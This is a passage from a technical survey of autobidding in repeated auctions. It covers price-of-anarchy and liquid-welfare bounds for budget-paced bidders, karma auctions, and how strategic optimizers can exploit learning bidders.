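For first-price auctions, the proof starts from a random bid that any agent could switch to. Suppose the agent values a good at v and the highest rival bid is b. The agent draws its bid z between 0 and γv with density 1/(t(v − z)). Here t is chosen later, and setting γ = 1 − e^(−t) makes the total probability 1. If z exceeds b, the agent gains v − z, which cancels the same factor in the density, so its expected utility is at least (γv − b)/t.

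If the agent cannot afford this plan, it can follow the plan only some of the time and otherwise stay out, and the guarantee still holds with v replaced by the capped value.

In equilibrium, each agent's utility must be at least as high as this alternative would bring. Let L_i be an agent's liquid value and P_i its average payment. An agent that wins less than its budget's worth has a utility of L_i − P_i, so its contribution to the optimum is at most

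(t/γ)(L_i − P_i) + b_i/γ

where b_i is the average price of the goods it would receive in the optimum. These prices add up to at most the total revenue. An agent that wins its budget's worth already contributes as much as it ever could. Adding up all agents and using P_i ≤ L_i gives a price of anarchy of at most

max(1 + 1/γ, t/γ) for t ≥ 1

The two terms are equal at t ≈ 1.841, where both are about 2.188. Without budgets, no agent reaches a cap, so the first term disappears and the best choice is t = 1, which gives e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58. Budgets thus raise the worst-case loss in first-price auctions from about 37% to about 54%.

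*Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for agents with a return constraint and no budget. Its bounds depend on λ, the weight an agent puts on payments (0 for a value maximiser, 1 for a utility maximiser).

| Auction | Constraint | Agents | Price of anarchy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, pacing equilibria only | Budget, return or both | Pacing agents | 2 | Lucier and colleagues |
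| Second-price, no overbidding | Budget | Utility maximisers | 2 | Kroll and colleagues |
| First-price, separate bids or one multiplier up to 1 | Budget | Utility maximisers | 2.188 | Kroll and colleagues |
| Ranked slots, each winner pays its own bid per click | Budget | Utility maximisers | 2.188 | Kroll and colleagues |
| Ranked slots, each winner pays the next bid per click, no overbidding | Budget | Utility maximisers | 2.582 | Kroll and colleagues |
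| All-pay | Budget | Utility maximisers | 3 | Kroll and colleagues |
| First-price | Return | All λ up to 0.79 | 2 | Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues |
| First-price | Return | Any mix of λ from 0 to 1 | 2.188 | Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues |
| First-price | Return | All λ at least 0.741 | At most 1.83 | Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues |
| First-price | Return | Utility maximisers only | 1.58 | Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues |

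Kroll and colleagues show that none of their bounds in the table can be improved. With return constraints, a market that mixes value and utility maximisers can do worse than a market with only one type. The bound stays at 2 until the λ of the most payment-sensitive agent reaches about 0.79, then rises to 2.188.

Second-price rules need the condition on overbidding. Suppose one agent values an item at 100 and bids 0, while another values it at 1 and bids 200. The second agent wins for free, and the first would have to pay 200 to win, so neither can gain by changing its bid. Yet 99% of the possible welfare is lost. Kroll and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that, on average, the most an agent could pay for what it wins, given its bids, does not exceed its liquid value.

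Value maximisers with budgets can do far worse than the table suggests. Kroll and colleagues cite earlier work in which the price of anarchy has no upper limit when such agents must use a single multiplier in first-price auctions. Those bad outcomes can't be pacing equilibria, because pacing equilibria always achieve at least half of the optimal liquid welfare.

Good reserve prices reduce the loss. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues suppose a seller can predict values well enough to set each item's reserve price to at least a fraction η of the most any agent would pay for it. If every item sells, the price of anarchy is at most 2 − η for value maximisers and e/(e − 1 + η) for utility maximisers. With η = 0.5, these bounds are 1.5 and about 1.23.

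### What liquid welfare ignores

Liquid welfare counts the value an agent wins only up to its budget. In the 100-round example, pacing raised the value the agent won from 40 to 50, but its contribution to liquid welfare stayed at 25, the agent's budget. Liquid welfare therefore doesn't include the gain that makes pacing worthwhile for an advertiser.

In the two-good market, all three pacing equilibria have a liquid welfare of 2, the highest possible, although total value is 20 in one and 16.8 in each of the other two. Giving each agent the good it values less would also produce a liquid welfare of 2, but a total value of only 4.

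Liquid welfare and the sum of values can also rank allocations in opposite orders. The table compares the market of agents C and D with a second market, in which C values the good at 100 and has a budget of 1, while D values it at 10 and has a budget of 9.

| Market | Allocation | Liquid welfare | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | C gets everything (equilibrium) | 1 | 10 |
| Original | C gets 10%, D gets 90% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
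| Second | C gets 10%, D gets 90% (equilibrium) | 10 | 19 |
| Second | C gets everything | 1 | 100 |

In the original market, the equilibrium that loses almost half of the liquid welfare achieves the highest possible sum of values. In the second market, the equilibrium achieves the highest possible liquid welfare but only 19% of the highest possible sum of values.

Dobzinski and Paes Leme defend the cap by arguing that an auctioneer should consider the money bidders have at the time of the auction, not what they might do with the goods afterwards. They also argue that it is natural to give more weight to advertisers who bring more money, because they keep an advertising market healthy. Gaitonde and colleagues add that the measure also works for agents that maximise clicks or other value instead of monetary profit.

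Part of the case for liquid welfare is convenience. Lucier and colleagues accept that the sum of values could be a reasonable objective when advertisers can express their goals in money, but consider it less suitable for theory because of the impossibility results. Those results are a good reason to prove theorems about liquid welfare, but they don't make high liquid welfare desirable in itself.

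The objection is strongest where a small budget reflects poverty rather than limited interest in the goods. Dobzinski and Paes Leme themselves say the measure would be wrong for hospital beds, where it would be "morally repugnant" to favour people for their ability to pay. The objection is weaker for advertising but still applies. A small firm with a well-targeted campaign may value an impression far more than a large rival does, but liquid welfare caps the small firm's total value at its budget.

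### Auctions in artificial currency

Some organisations avoid the problem by having participants bid with credits instead of money. Food banks bid for donations this way, and universities have used similar systems to allocate course places. The credits buy nothing outside the auctions, so the most an agent could pay no longer measures a benefit in money. Researchers judge these systems by the value people receive and by fairness.

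*To Spend or to Gain* (Berriaud, Elokda et al., 2024) studies learning in karma auctions, where the auctioneer redistributes all payments equally after each round. In the main example, N commuters bid each day for a few places on an uncongested road. The highest bidders get the places, and each pays the highest losing bid. The value of a place to a commuter is how much a delay would hurt them that day, so commuters aim to save karma for the days when being late matters most.

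An agent bids its value for the saved time divided by a shadow price μ, as a value maximiser with money would. It then updates

μ ← μ + ε(z − g)

where z is its payment and g its share of the redistributed karma. The share g takes the place of the target spend rate ρ. Agents can't all run down their holdings at once, because the total amount of karma never changes, so each agent tries to spend what it receives.

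Suppose four agents compete for one place and the price is 0.8. Everyone receives 0.2, so the winner loses 0.6 and each loser gains 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the winner's μ rises by 0.06 and the others fall by 0.02 each, which leaves the average unchanged. Doubling every agent's μ would halve all bids without changing any winner, so there are infinitely many possible rest points. The fixed average determines which of them the agents can reach. To keep the average fixed, the rule clips only the value of μ used to calculate a bid, not μ itself. A lower limit on that value prevents an agent from making very large bids while it is still learning what karma is worth.

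Redistribution also gives losers a reason to bid more. If the highest losing bid in the example were 0.9 instead of 0.8, everyone would receive 0.225. An agent that uses the pacing rule misses some of these gains, so its average regret against a fixed distribution of rival bids doesn't vanish. The remaining regret is proportional to the typical gap between neighbouring bids divided by the number of agents, so it is small when there are many agents.

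Berriaud and colleagues prove that when all agents use the rule, their shadow prices converge on average to a single rest point as the horizon T grows. Like Balseiro and Gur's proof for money, theirs assumes strong monotonicity, but it applies this assumption to payments minus receipts and only compares states with the same average μ. Initial holdings must also grow with the horizon, though more slowly than T. An agent's μ can rise by at most ε times its initial holdings, so if holdings stayed fixed while the steps shrank, μ could hardly rise. In simulations with 50 agents and five places, half of the agents started at μ = 5 and half at μ = 6, and they converged towards 5.5. Using the rule is also an approximate Nash equilibrium when many auctions run in parallel and the same agents rarely meet again.

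If all agents draw their values from the same distribution, they end up with the same μ. The agents with the highest values then bid the most, so the allocation maximises the sum of values without any use of money.

When agents have different distributions, Berriaud and colleagues claim efficiency only among agents of the same type. Suppose every delay became twice as bad for one commuter. That commuter's μ would double relative to the others, and the same people would win as before. At the rest point, everyone spends the same amount of karma on average, because everyone receives the same amount. The system therefore gives people equal purchasing power and helps them choose their most important days, but it can't detect that one person's needs are greater than another's every day.

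## Welfare guarantees that do not need convergence

The bound of one half in the previous section applies to pacing equilibria, which learning agents may never reach. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that agents using gradient pacing still achieve at least half of the optimal liquid welfare, up to an error that becomes negligible over long horizons. This holds even if the multipliers cycle or move chaotically, because the proof relies on how much each agent spends, not on the path its multiplier takes.

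### The half-optimal theorem

Suppose n agents with values of at most v̄ all use gradient pacing in a core auction. Over T rounds,

expected liquid welfare ≥ ½ · OPT − C · n · v̄ · √(T log(v̄nT))

OPT is the highest ex ante liquid welfare that any allocation could achieve, including one chosen with knowledge of all values and budgets. The constant C is about ½ in the proof. With ten agents, values of at most 1 and a million rounds, the error term is about 0.02 per round. If OPT is 0.5 per round, the theorem guarantees a liquid welfare of about 0.23 per round. With 10,000 rounds, the error term is 0.17 and the guarantee falls to 0.08.

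In a core auction, no group of bidders could improve on the outcome by making a separate deal with the seller. Let b_k be agent k's bid per unit, x_k the amount it receives and p_k its payment. The auction must satisfy two conditions:

1. No agent pays more than its bid for what it receives, so p_k ≤ b_k x_k.
2. For every group S of agents and every feasible allocation y,

Σ_{k∉S} p_k + Σ_{k∈S} b_k x_k ≥ Σ_{k∈S} b_k y_k

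Suppose one agent wins an item with a bid of 1.0 and another loses with a bid of 0.8. If S contains only the loser, the second condition requires the winner to pay at least 0.8. First-price and second-price auctions meet this requirement. A third-price auction can fail it, because the winner might pay only 0.2, and the loser and the seller would then both prefer a deal at 0.5. Auctions for ranked ad slots also qualify if each winner pays the next-highest bid per click.

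The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- **All agents pace.** Each agent starts with μ = 0, updates μ by the gradient rule, never bids above its value and bids its full value whenever μ = 0. While μ is positive, it may use any bid up to its value, so it doesn't have to bid exactly v/(1+μ).
- **Values are independent across rounds.** Each round's values come from the same distribution, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Within a round, the agents' values may be correlated in any way.

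Unlike the convergence results, the theorem doesn't require strong monotonicity, own-spend dominance or small steps. Agents may use different step sizes, and the bound is the same for all of them.

### What an agent spends while it is pacing

As in the bound for pacing equilibria, an agent can contribute less to welfare than it would in the best allocation only if the value it wins is less than its budget. The proof shows that an agent that spends much less than its budget must often bid its full value.

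To see why, we can divide the agent's campaign into epochs, each of which starts in a round with μ = 0 and ends just before the next such round. The table shows six rounds for an agent with ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1.

| Epoch | μ at the start of each round | Payments | Total paid | ρ × (number of rounds − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–3 | 0, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Round 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
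| Rounds 5–6 | 0, 0.02 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The total paid is never below the value in the last column. This follows from the identity that links payments to changes in μ. Each epoch starts with μ at zero. If the epoch has more than one round, μ is positive at the start of the last one, so the agent must have paid more than ρ per round, on average, before the last round.

Because the agent never pays more than an item is worth to it, the value it wins is at least as large as its payments. Adding up all epochs gives

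value won ≥ Σ (value − payment, in rounds with μ = 0) + ρ × (number of rounds with μ > 0)

The first sum subtracts the payments because the second term already counts them.

This inequality is enough to show that liquid welfare is optimal in some markets, including the one with three budgeted agents whose multipliers cycle forever. When an agent has μ = 0, it bids 10 for its favourite good against a rival bid of at most 2, so it wins a value of 10. In the remaining rounds, it wins an average value of at least about 1 per round. Each agent has a budget of 1 per round, so all three contribute their full budgets to liquid welfare.

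### Charging lost value to payments

Other markets lose liquid welfare, and the proof bounds the loss by comparing it with the seller's revenue. The benchmark is a fixed allocation that achieves OPT. We can assume that it gives each agent an average value of at most ρ per round, since any value above that wouldn't count towards liquid welfare.

Consider the agents that win less than their budget's worth over the campaign. In any one round, let S be those among them with μ = 0. They bid their full values, so the core condition implies

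Σ_S (value won − payment) ≥ Σ_S (benchmark value) − (all payments in the round)

As in a pacing equilibrium, the payments cover the value that these agents miss.

Now give every agent a credit R. In a round with μ = 0, the credit is the value that the benchmark gives the agent, and in a round with μ > 0 it is ρ. The two inequalities together show that the agents below their budgets win at least their total credit minus all payments. Agents that reach their budgets contribute ρT each, which is at least their credit up to a small error. Adding up both groups gives

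liquid welfare ≥ total credit − total payments − error

The expected total credit is at least OPT, because in rounds with μ > 0 the credit uses ρ in place of the benchmark's average value, which is at most ρ. Total payments are again at most the liquid welfare, so moving them to the left side gives 2 × liquid welfare ≥ OPT − error in expectation, which is the theorem.

### Why values must be independent across rounds

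The small error for agents that reach their budgets depends on independence. Such an agent contributes exactly ρT, but without independence its credit could be much larger if the benchmark allocated it unusually valuable items in exactly the rounds where μ = 0.

This is unlikely because the agent's μ in a round depends only on earlier rounds, which are independent of the current values. The agent is like a gambler who must decide whether to play before each coin toss, and so can't raise the average payoff by choosing which tosses to play. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the credit exceeds ρT by more than v̄√(T log(v̄nT)) with probability at most 1/(v̄nT)².

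The theorem can fail if demand comes in bursts. Suppose a sports shop and a general store compete in second-price auctions for a million rounds. Only 10,000 of the items are worth anything to either shop, and each is worth 3 to the sports shop and 1 to the general store. The sports shop has a budget of 30,000, or 0.03 per round, and the general store has plenty of money. The best allocation gives the sports shop all 10,000 valuable items, for a liquid welfare of 30,000.

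If each round has an independent 1% chance of offering a valuable item, the sports shop spends about 0.01 per round on average. This is below its target, so μ stays close to zero and the shop wins all the valuable items.

Suppose instead that the valuable items come in one block at a random time. Each round still has a 1% chance of falling in the block, but the rounds are no longer independent. The sports shop starts the block with μ = 0 and pays 1 for each item, far above its target. With ε = 0.01, μ reaches 2 after about 200 rounds, and the shop's bid falls to the general store's bid of 1. From then on, the shop wins only about 3% of the items. It gets about 500 items worth 1,500, while the general store gets 9,500 items worth 9,500. Liquid welfare is 11,000, or 37% of the optimum. If the campaign, the block and the budget all grow in proportion, this share falls towards 35%, so no guarantee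 of half the optimum can hold for such markets. The share can be smaller still if the sports shop's value is higher and its budget is raised to match.

Real advertising demand has daily patterns and sudden surges, which makes independence across rounds probably the least realistic of the theorem's assumptions.

### Low regret is not enough in second-price auctions

In several auction formats without budgets, low regret for every agent implies good welfare bounds. Gaitonde and colleagues give a second-price example in which this implication fails completely once agents have budgets.

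A small agent values every item at 2 and has a budget of 0.01 per round. A large agent values every item at 1 and has a budget of 1 per round. The small agent always bids 2 and the large agent always bids 0, so the small agent wins everything for free and could not do better. The large agent could win only by bidding above 2 for items worth 1 to it. Both therefore have zero regret if they maximise utility, and also if they maximise value without overbidding.

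| Bidding | Small agent wins | Large agent wins | Liquid welfare per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-regret bids of 2 and 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Gradient pacing | about 1% | about 99% | about 1.00 |
| Optimum | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.005 |

In this example, an outcome with zero regret achieves about 1% of the optimal liquid welfare, and the share would shrink if the small agent had a smaller budget. Gradient pacing avoids this outcome because an agent with money left must bid its full value. The large agent therefore bids 1 even while it is losing, which raises the price the small agent pays from 0 to 1. The small agent can then afford only about 1% of the items.

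Neither agent in the example bids above its value. But the small agent's bids would commit it to paying up to 2 per round when its liquid value is only 0.01. The overbidding condition of Kroll and colleagues rules out such bids.

### First-price auctions: a guarantee for any competitive learner

The example doesn't work in first-price auctions. An agent that bids 2 to keep rivals away also pays 2 for each item it wins. If it bids close to zero instead, the large agent could win cheaply and would regret not doing so.

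*Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) turned this difference into a general theorem. Each agent may use any learning algorithm whose competitive ratio is at most γ against the best fixed multiplier up to 1, apart from a regret term that is small relative to T. When γ = 1, this means vanishing regret. Values may change over time in any way, as long as they are at most 1. Liquid welfare is then at least the optimum divided by about γ + ½, apart from small terms. For γ up to 1.73, the exact divisor is 1 + √(1+γ), which is about 2.41 when γ = 1.

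The proof uses what an agent could have earned with multipliers up to some number λ below 1. Let L* be the agent's contribution to the optimal liquid welfare.

- If a multiplier of λ would have used up the agent's budget B, every unit of money would have bought a value of at least 1/λ. Utility would then have been almost (1/λ − 1)B, which is at least (1/λ − 1)L*.
- If a multiplier of λ would have left money over, the budget doesn't limit any smaller multiplier either. The agent could then draw its multiplier at random between 0 and λ, much like the random bid in the previous section. Its expected utility would be at least c(λL* − P), where P is the total price of the items that the optimum gives it and c = −1/ln(1−λ).

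At least one fixed multiplier does as well as the random draw does on average, so the agent's actual utility is at least 1/γ of these amounts. Adding up all agents and charging the prices P to the seller's revenue shows that the optimum is at most the liquid welfare multiplied by

max( 1 + 1/λ, γλ/(1−λ), −γ ln(1−λ)/λ )

For γ = 1, the best choice is λ = 1/√2, which makes the first two terms equal to 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

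Fikioris and Tardos also show that the divisor can't be lower than the larger of 2 and γ, even if each agent is competitive against the best sequence of separate bids. The bound of 2 comes from a market like that of agents C and D in the previous section. The bound of γ comes from a market where nearly all the possible value comes from one agent, which has no effective budget limit. If that agent wins only a fraction 1/γ of the items, it is still γ-competitive, but welfare is only about 1/γ of the optimum.

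The theorem's usefulness depends on the γ that agents can achieve. Fikioris and Tardos give an algorithm that achieves the best known ratio against an adversary, T/B. The algorithm treats a fine grid of multipliers as the actions in a bandits-with-knapsacks problem and requires agents to observe the highest rival bid after each round. Its regret term vanishes relative to T only if the budget grows faster than √T.

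Values are at most 1 in this result, so B is the budget in units of the highest possible value. Suppose an advertiser values its best impression at $1 and has $10,000 to spend over a million auctions. Then B/T is 0.01 and γ is 100. If agents have different budgets, the largest γ determines the bound.

| B/T | Competitive ratio γ | Guaranteed share of optimal liquid welfare | Upper limit on any such guarantee |
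|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 21% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 1% |

With this algorithm, the guarantee therefore gives advertisers with tight budgets almost nothing, while the half-optimal theorem for gradient pacing doesn't weaken as budgets shrink in proportion. However, a market of learning agents may be easier than the worst case. Yang and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns second-price auctions, so it doesn't rule out vanishing regret for every agent in first-price auctions.

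The theorem requires each agent to be competitive with high probability, because being competitive on average would not be enough. An agent that usually wins nothing and occasionally wins a huge value could have a high average utility, but liquid welfare counts its value only up to its budget, so most of that huge value would be excluded.

Fikioris and Tardos also cover agents for which each extra win is worth less than the one before, as when an advertiser reaches the same people repeatedly. The divisor becomes (2 + γ + √(γ² + 4))/2, or about 2.62 for γ = 1. They leave open whether any algorithm can guarantee such agents a low competitive ratio, because an agent's past wins change the value of every later item.

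### Agents that also have return constraints

Lucier and colleagues extended the half-optimal theorem to agents that also have a return-on-spend constraint with target τ. An agent that bids v/τ (μ = τ − 1) always satisfies this constraint, because it never pays more than v/τ for an item. But it may miss items that it could have paid for with the surplus from cheaper ones.

Their algorithm keeps a separate shadow price for each constraint. After a payment z and a win worth w (both zero after a loss), the agent updates

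μ_R ← μ_R + η(τz − w)

μ_B ← μ_B + η(z − ρ)

and in the next round uses the larger of the two, or zero if both are negative. It updates both prices even though only one of them determined the bid. Neither price is clipped, so each one records how much room the agent has left under its constraint. Both start at levels that make a violation impossible, and μ_R starts at τ − 1.

In the earlier 100-round example, the price is 0.5, values alternate between 1.0 and 0.6, there is no budget and τ = 1.8. The agent starts with μ_R = 0.8 and uses a large step, η = 1, to suit the short horizon. Each high-value win lowers μ_R by 0.1. After six such wins, μ_R is 0.2 and the agent bids 0.5 for the next low-value item, which it wins because ties go to it. This raises μ_R by 0.3, so the agent needs three more high-value wins before it can win another low-value item. By round 100 it has won all 50 high-value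 items and 15 low-value ones, one low-value item fewer than the best possible result. Its total value is 59 for payments of 32.5, a ratio of 1.82.

When all agents use this algorithm in a core auction, expected liquid welfare is at least half of OPT minus an error of the same order as before. The same framework covers agents with only a budget by setting τ = 1, so the market can include both kinds of agents.

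The proof replaces the threshold μ = 0 with μ = τ − 1. Below the threshold, an agent bids at least v/τ, its full willingness to pay under the return constraint. If it loses, the winner pays at least the liquid value the agent lost. Above the threshold, the agent must be using the budget price, because μ_R never exceeds τ − 1, so it spends about ρ per round, as in an epoch.

Step sizes matter more here than in the budget-only theorem. Each time μ crosses the threshold, the spending count can be off by up to v̄ + ρ, and if crossings are frequent, the total error could be as large as the welfare. Lucier and colleagues avoid this by treating rounds near the threshold separately and limiting the step size to order √(log T/T).

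### Optimistic updates

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Gaitonde and colleagues extended the welfare guarantee to three optimistic algorithms, which adjust μ using a forecast of the next spending error. These are optimistic gradient descent, optimistic mirror descent (in the version based on squared distance) and optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader. Different agents may use different algorithms. The bound becomes

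expected liquid welfare ≥ (1 − c) · ½ · OPT − error

where c = 4v̄√(ε/ρ) for the agent with the largest ε/ρ, and the error has the same order as before.

The extra loss arises because a forecast can move μ without a matching payment. Under optimistic gradient descent, for example, an agent may spend up to v̄ less in an epoch than the original argument requires. This shortfall is a small fraction of the total in a long epoch. In a short epoch, μ has no time to rise far above zero, so the agent bids close to its full value. The proof therefore counts any round with μ ≤ c as a round of nearly full bidding.

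The loss can be noticeable over realistic horizons. With v̄ = 1, ρ = 0.25 and a million rounds, a step size of 0.001 gives c ≈ 0.25, which lowers the guaranteed share from 50% to about 37% before accounting for the error term. With the usual step size of 1/√T, c shrinks only in proportion to T^(−1/4).

For the last two algorithms, the welfare guarantee holds for any forecasts of magnitude at most v̄, however inaccurate. An individual agent still needs reasonable forecasts to have low regret. Gaitonde and colleagues give no such welfare guarantee for multiplicative updates, a common pacing rule.

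### What half of the optimum means for a market

The market of agents C and D from the previous section shows that half is the best possible guarantee for gradient pacing. With second-price payments, both agents start by bidding their full values. C wins and pays 1, which is exactly its target, and D pays nothing, so neither multiplier ever moves. The agents therefore start and stay in the equilibrium that loses almost half of the liquid welfare.

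Many markets achieve much more than half the optimal liquid welfare, and the proof gives a way to recognise some of them. Apart from the error term, liquid welfare is at least OPT minus the seller's revenue. If payments are 60% of liquid welfare, liquid welfare must be at least 1/1.6, or about 62%, of the optimum. Large losses are possible only when the seller collects most of the liquid welfare. But high revenue doesn't imply a large loss. If every agent spends its whole budget, revenue equals liquid welfare and no welfare is lost.

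The guarantee applies to the market as a whole, so it doesn't protect individual agents. D wins nothing in the example, while the best allocation would give it 90% of the items. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each day or week of a campaign, because it covers total value over all T rounds, averaged over random values. Like any bound on liquid welfare, it doesn't count value that agents win above their budgets.

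A platform can't use the theorem to choose between first-price and second-price payments, because both have the same guarantee even though their actual results may differ. Gaitonde and colleagues ask whether a weaker but fairer benchmark could replace OPT, so that learning agents might come close to the benchmark instead of reaching only half of it.

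## Manipulation: learners facing strategic rivals and their own users

The half-optimal theorem for gradient pacing assumes that every agent follows its learning rule. A bidder that knows its rivals' rules might earn more by planning against them. An optimizer is a bidder that plans this way, and a learner is a rival it plans against.

In the two-good market, suppose both agents start with multipliers of 1/2. A then fixes its multiplier at 5/6, while B keeps using the pacing rule. B lowers its multiplier to about 1/6, which brings the market to the unequal equilibrium that favours A. A's value rises from 10 to 10.8 per round for the same payment of 1, and B's value falls from 10 to 6.

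In Stackelberg play, a leader commits to a strategy, which may be random, and a follower responds as well as it can. The leader's Stackelberg value is the most it can get per round this way.

### How an optimizer exploits learners without budgets

Without budgets, an optimizer can get about its Stackelberg value from any learner with vanishing regret by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round and waiting for the learner to find the best response. Against many common algorithms, it can get more by changing its strategy over time. In the following game, the first number in each cell is the optimizer's payoff and the second is the learner's.

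| | Learner plays X | Learner plays Y | Learner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Up | 2, 1.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Optimizer plays Down | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 4, 1 |

The optimizer would like to play Down against Z, but a learner that expects Down plays Y. To make Z a best response, the optimizer must play Up at least half the time, which gives it an average of 2. Always playing Up also gives it 2, because the learner then chooses X. The Stackelberg value is therefore 2.

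Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, which is roughly how multiplicative weights behaves. The optimizer plays Up for 50 rounds and then Down for 50. The learner plays X in the first half. In the second half, X's total stays at 55, and Z's overtakes it after six rounds. Y is the best reply to Down, but its total starts the second half at zero and doesn't catch up with Z's before the end. The optimizer earns 2 in each of 56 rounds and 4 in each of the other 44, an average of 2.88 per round.

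The learner has almost no regret, since it earned 99 and its best fixed action would have earned 100. But if it had played Y every time it played Z, it would have earned 44 more. Swap regret measures this loss by comparing what the learner earned with what it would have earned by consistently replacing one action with another. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos recount earlier proofs that no optimizer can earn much more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret, and that in general no weaker condition guarantees this.

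Agents with budgets can't use this remedy. Because of the spend-or-save dilemma, they can't guarantee low regret against every sequence of rival bids, let alone low swap regret. Researchers have instead bounded the optimizer's gain directly for particular learning rules.

### When every win is worth the same

The simplest case is the direct bid update, b ← b + η(ρ − z), for agents that value every win equally. Scale money so that all the agents' budgets per round add up to 1. Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that an agent with a share ρ of all budgets, a first bid of ρ and a step size of η = 1/√T wins at least

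ρT − 3√T

rounds, whatever its rivals do. They may even collude, as long as they stay within their budgets. An agent with a tenth of the money wins at least 97,000 of a million rounds, close to its proportional share of 100,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is 700 wins, compared with a proportional share of 1,000. The result holds for first-price and second-price auctions.

The proof treats the rivals as one coalition with a budget share of c = 1 − ρ. The learner's rule is deterministic, so the coalition can predict the learner's bid b in every round. An optimal strategy for the coalition is to bid exactly b and choose who wins the tie. It then pays the lowest possible price when it wins, and when it loses, the learner pays as much as possible and bids less later. The coalition only has to choose which rounds to win.

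It could still try to steer the learner's bid, for instance by losing while the bid is high and winning once it has fallen. To limit the gain from steering, the proof uses a potential function, a quantity that depends only on the learner's current bid:

Φ(b) = (b²/2 − (1 + c)b)/η

The proof also charges the coalition ρ for each unit it spends and credits it with ρc per round for its budget. For each round, add up the coalition's win (1 or 0), the charge, the credit and the change in Φ. Apart from an error of order η, the sum is

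- **If the coalition wins:** 1 − ρb + ρc + ρ(b − 1 − c) = c
- **If the coalition loses:** ρc + (ρ − b)(b − 1 − c) = c − (b − 1)²

Neither sum exceeds c. The coalition stays within its budget, so the charges over the whole campaign can't exceed the credits. The coalition's total wins are therefore at most cT, plus the total fall in Φ, plus an error of order ηT. Φ can't fall by more than 2/η, whatever path the bid takes. With η = 1/√T, the two extra terms come to at most 3√T.

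If all agents use this rule, none can gain more than order √T wins by switching to another strategy, so using it is an approximate Nash equilibrium, even in a small market.

### Why a budgeted optimizer may need two phases

When values vary, an optimizer with a budget may do better with two strategies than with one. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos give a second-price example in which both bidders maximise value. The learner has a budget of 1 per round and values the item at 1/2 in a third of the rounds and at 1 in the others. It bids α times its value and adjusts α until it spends its budget. α may rise above 1 because the learner has no other use for its money. The optimizer values every item at 1 and, in this version, has a budget of 1/8 per round.

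Suppose the optimizer always bids α, and ties go to the learner. The optimizer wins whenever the learner's value is 1/2, and pays α/2. In the other rounds the learner wins and pays α. The learner's spending equals its budget when α is 1.5, so each of the optimizer's wins costs 0.75. The optimizer then spends an average of 0.25 per round, twice its budget.

The optimizer could cut its spending by bidding α in a random subset of rounds and α/2 in the rest. It loses the rest, but the learner pays only α/2 in each of them. The learner therefore has money to spare and raises its multiplier, which makes the optimizer's remaining wins more expensive.

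| Optimizer's strategy | Learner's α | Price per win | Spending per round | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid α in 3/7 of rounds, at random | 1.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 14.3% |
| Bid α in every round | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 33.3% |
| Bid α/2 in every round | 2 | no wins | 0 | 0% |
| Bid α in the first half, α/2 in the second | 1.5, then 2 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 16.7% |

The optimizer does best by overspending in one half of the campaign and spending nothing in the other. With a single strategy and a budget of s per round, it wins a share s/(1 − s) of the rounds for s up to 1/4. This curve bends upwards because the cost per win falls as the optimizer spends more. A straight line between two points on the curve therefore lies above it, and the optimizer can reach any point on that line by dividing its time between the two corresponding strategies. For budgets above 1/4 the curve bends downwards,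 so one strategy is enough.

The Budgeted Stackelberg Equilibrium generalises this plan. The optimizer chooses a strategy for each of two phases and the share q of rounds in the first phase to

maximise q V₁ + (1 − q) V₂ subject to q P₁ + (1 − q) P₂ ≤ ρ_O

where V and P are its average value and payment per round in each phase and ρ_O is its budget per round. In each phase, the learner uses its best response that spends no more than its own budget ρ_L per round.

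An optimizer with one budget needs at most two phases. Each strategy corresponds to a point in a plane, with payment on one axis and value on the other, and the best mixture lies on a line between two of these points. By the same argument, an optimizer with k separate budgets needs at most k + 1 phases. An optimizer without a budget needs only one phase, as in ordinary Stackelberg play.

Even with a single phase, the optimizer can gain at the learner's expense. Suppose both bidders have a budget of 1 per round and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the pacing equilibrium, both use a multiplier of 6 and win a value of 1/3 per round. The optimizer can do better by bidding α(v/√3 + 1/3) when its value is v, where α is the learner's multiplier. It then bids substantial amounts even for items worth nothing to it. These bids raise the learner's payments and push the learner's multiplier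 down to 4.82, which makes the optimizer's own wins cheaper. The optimizer's value rises to about 0.36 per round and the learner's falls to about 0.29.

### What a proportional controller concedes

An optimizer could try to get more than its equilibrium value by switching strategies so often that the learner never catches up. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos prove that this doesn't work in repeated auctions if the learner uses the direct multiplier update, α ← α + η(ρ_L − z), which is a proportional controller. With V* as the optimizer's equilibrium value per round, its expected total is at most

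V*T + O(T√η + 1/η)

which is V*T + O(T^(2/3)) for a step size of order T^(−2/3). Over a million rounds, the excess is about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants.

The bound holds for first-price and second-price auctions. The two bidders' values may be correlated within a round but must be independent across rounds, and the learner's first multiplier must be at most ρ_L. The learner's value must be either zero or at least some fixed fraction of the optimizer's value, which is true, for instance, if all values are whole numbers of cents. In first-price auctions, V* is based on the learner responding with its best multiplier, though another kind of bidding might serve the learner better.

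The proof uses the same kind of potential argument as the direct bid update. Let R* be the most that the optimizer can earn per round against a learner that best-responds, after paying a shadow price for its own spending. With τ rounds left and the learner at multiplier α, the optimizer can earn at most

(R* + error) · τ + G(α)/η

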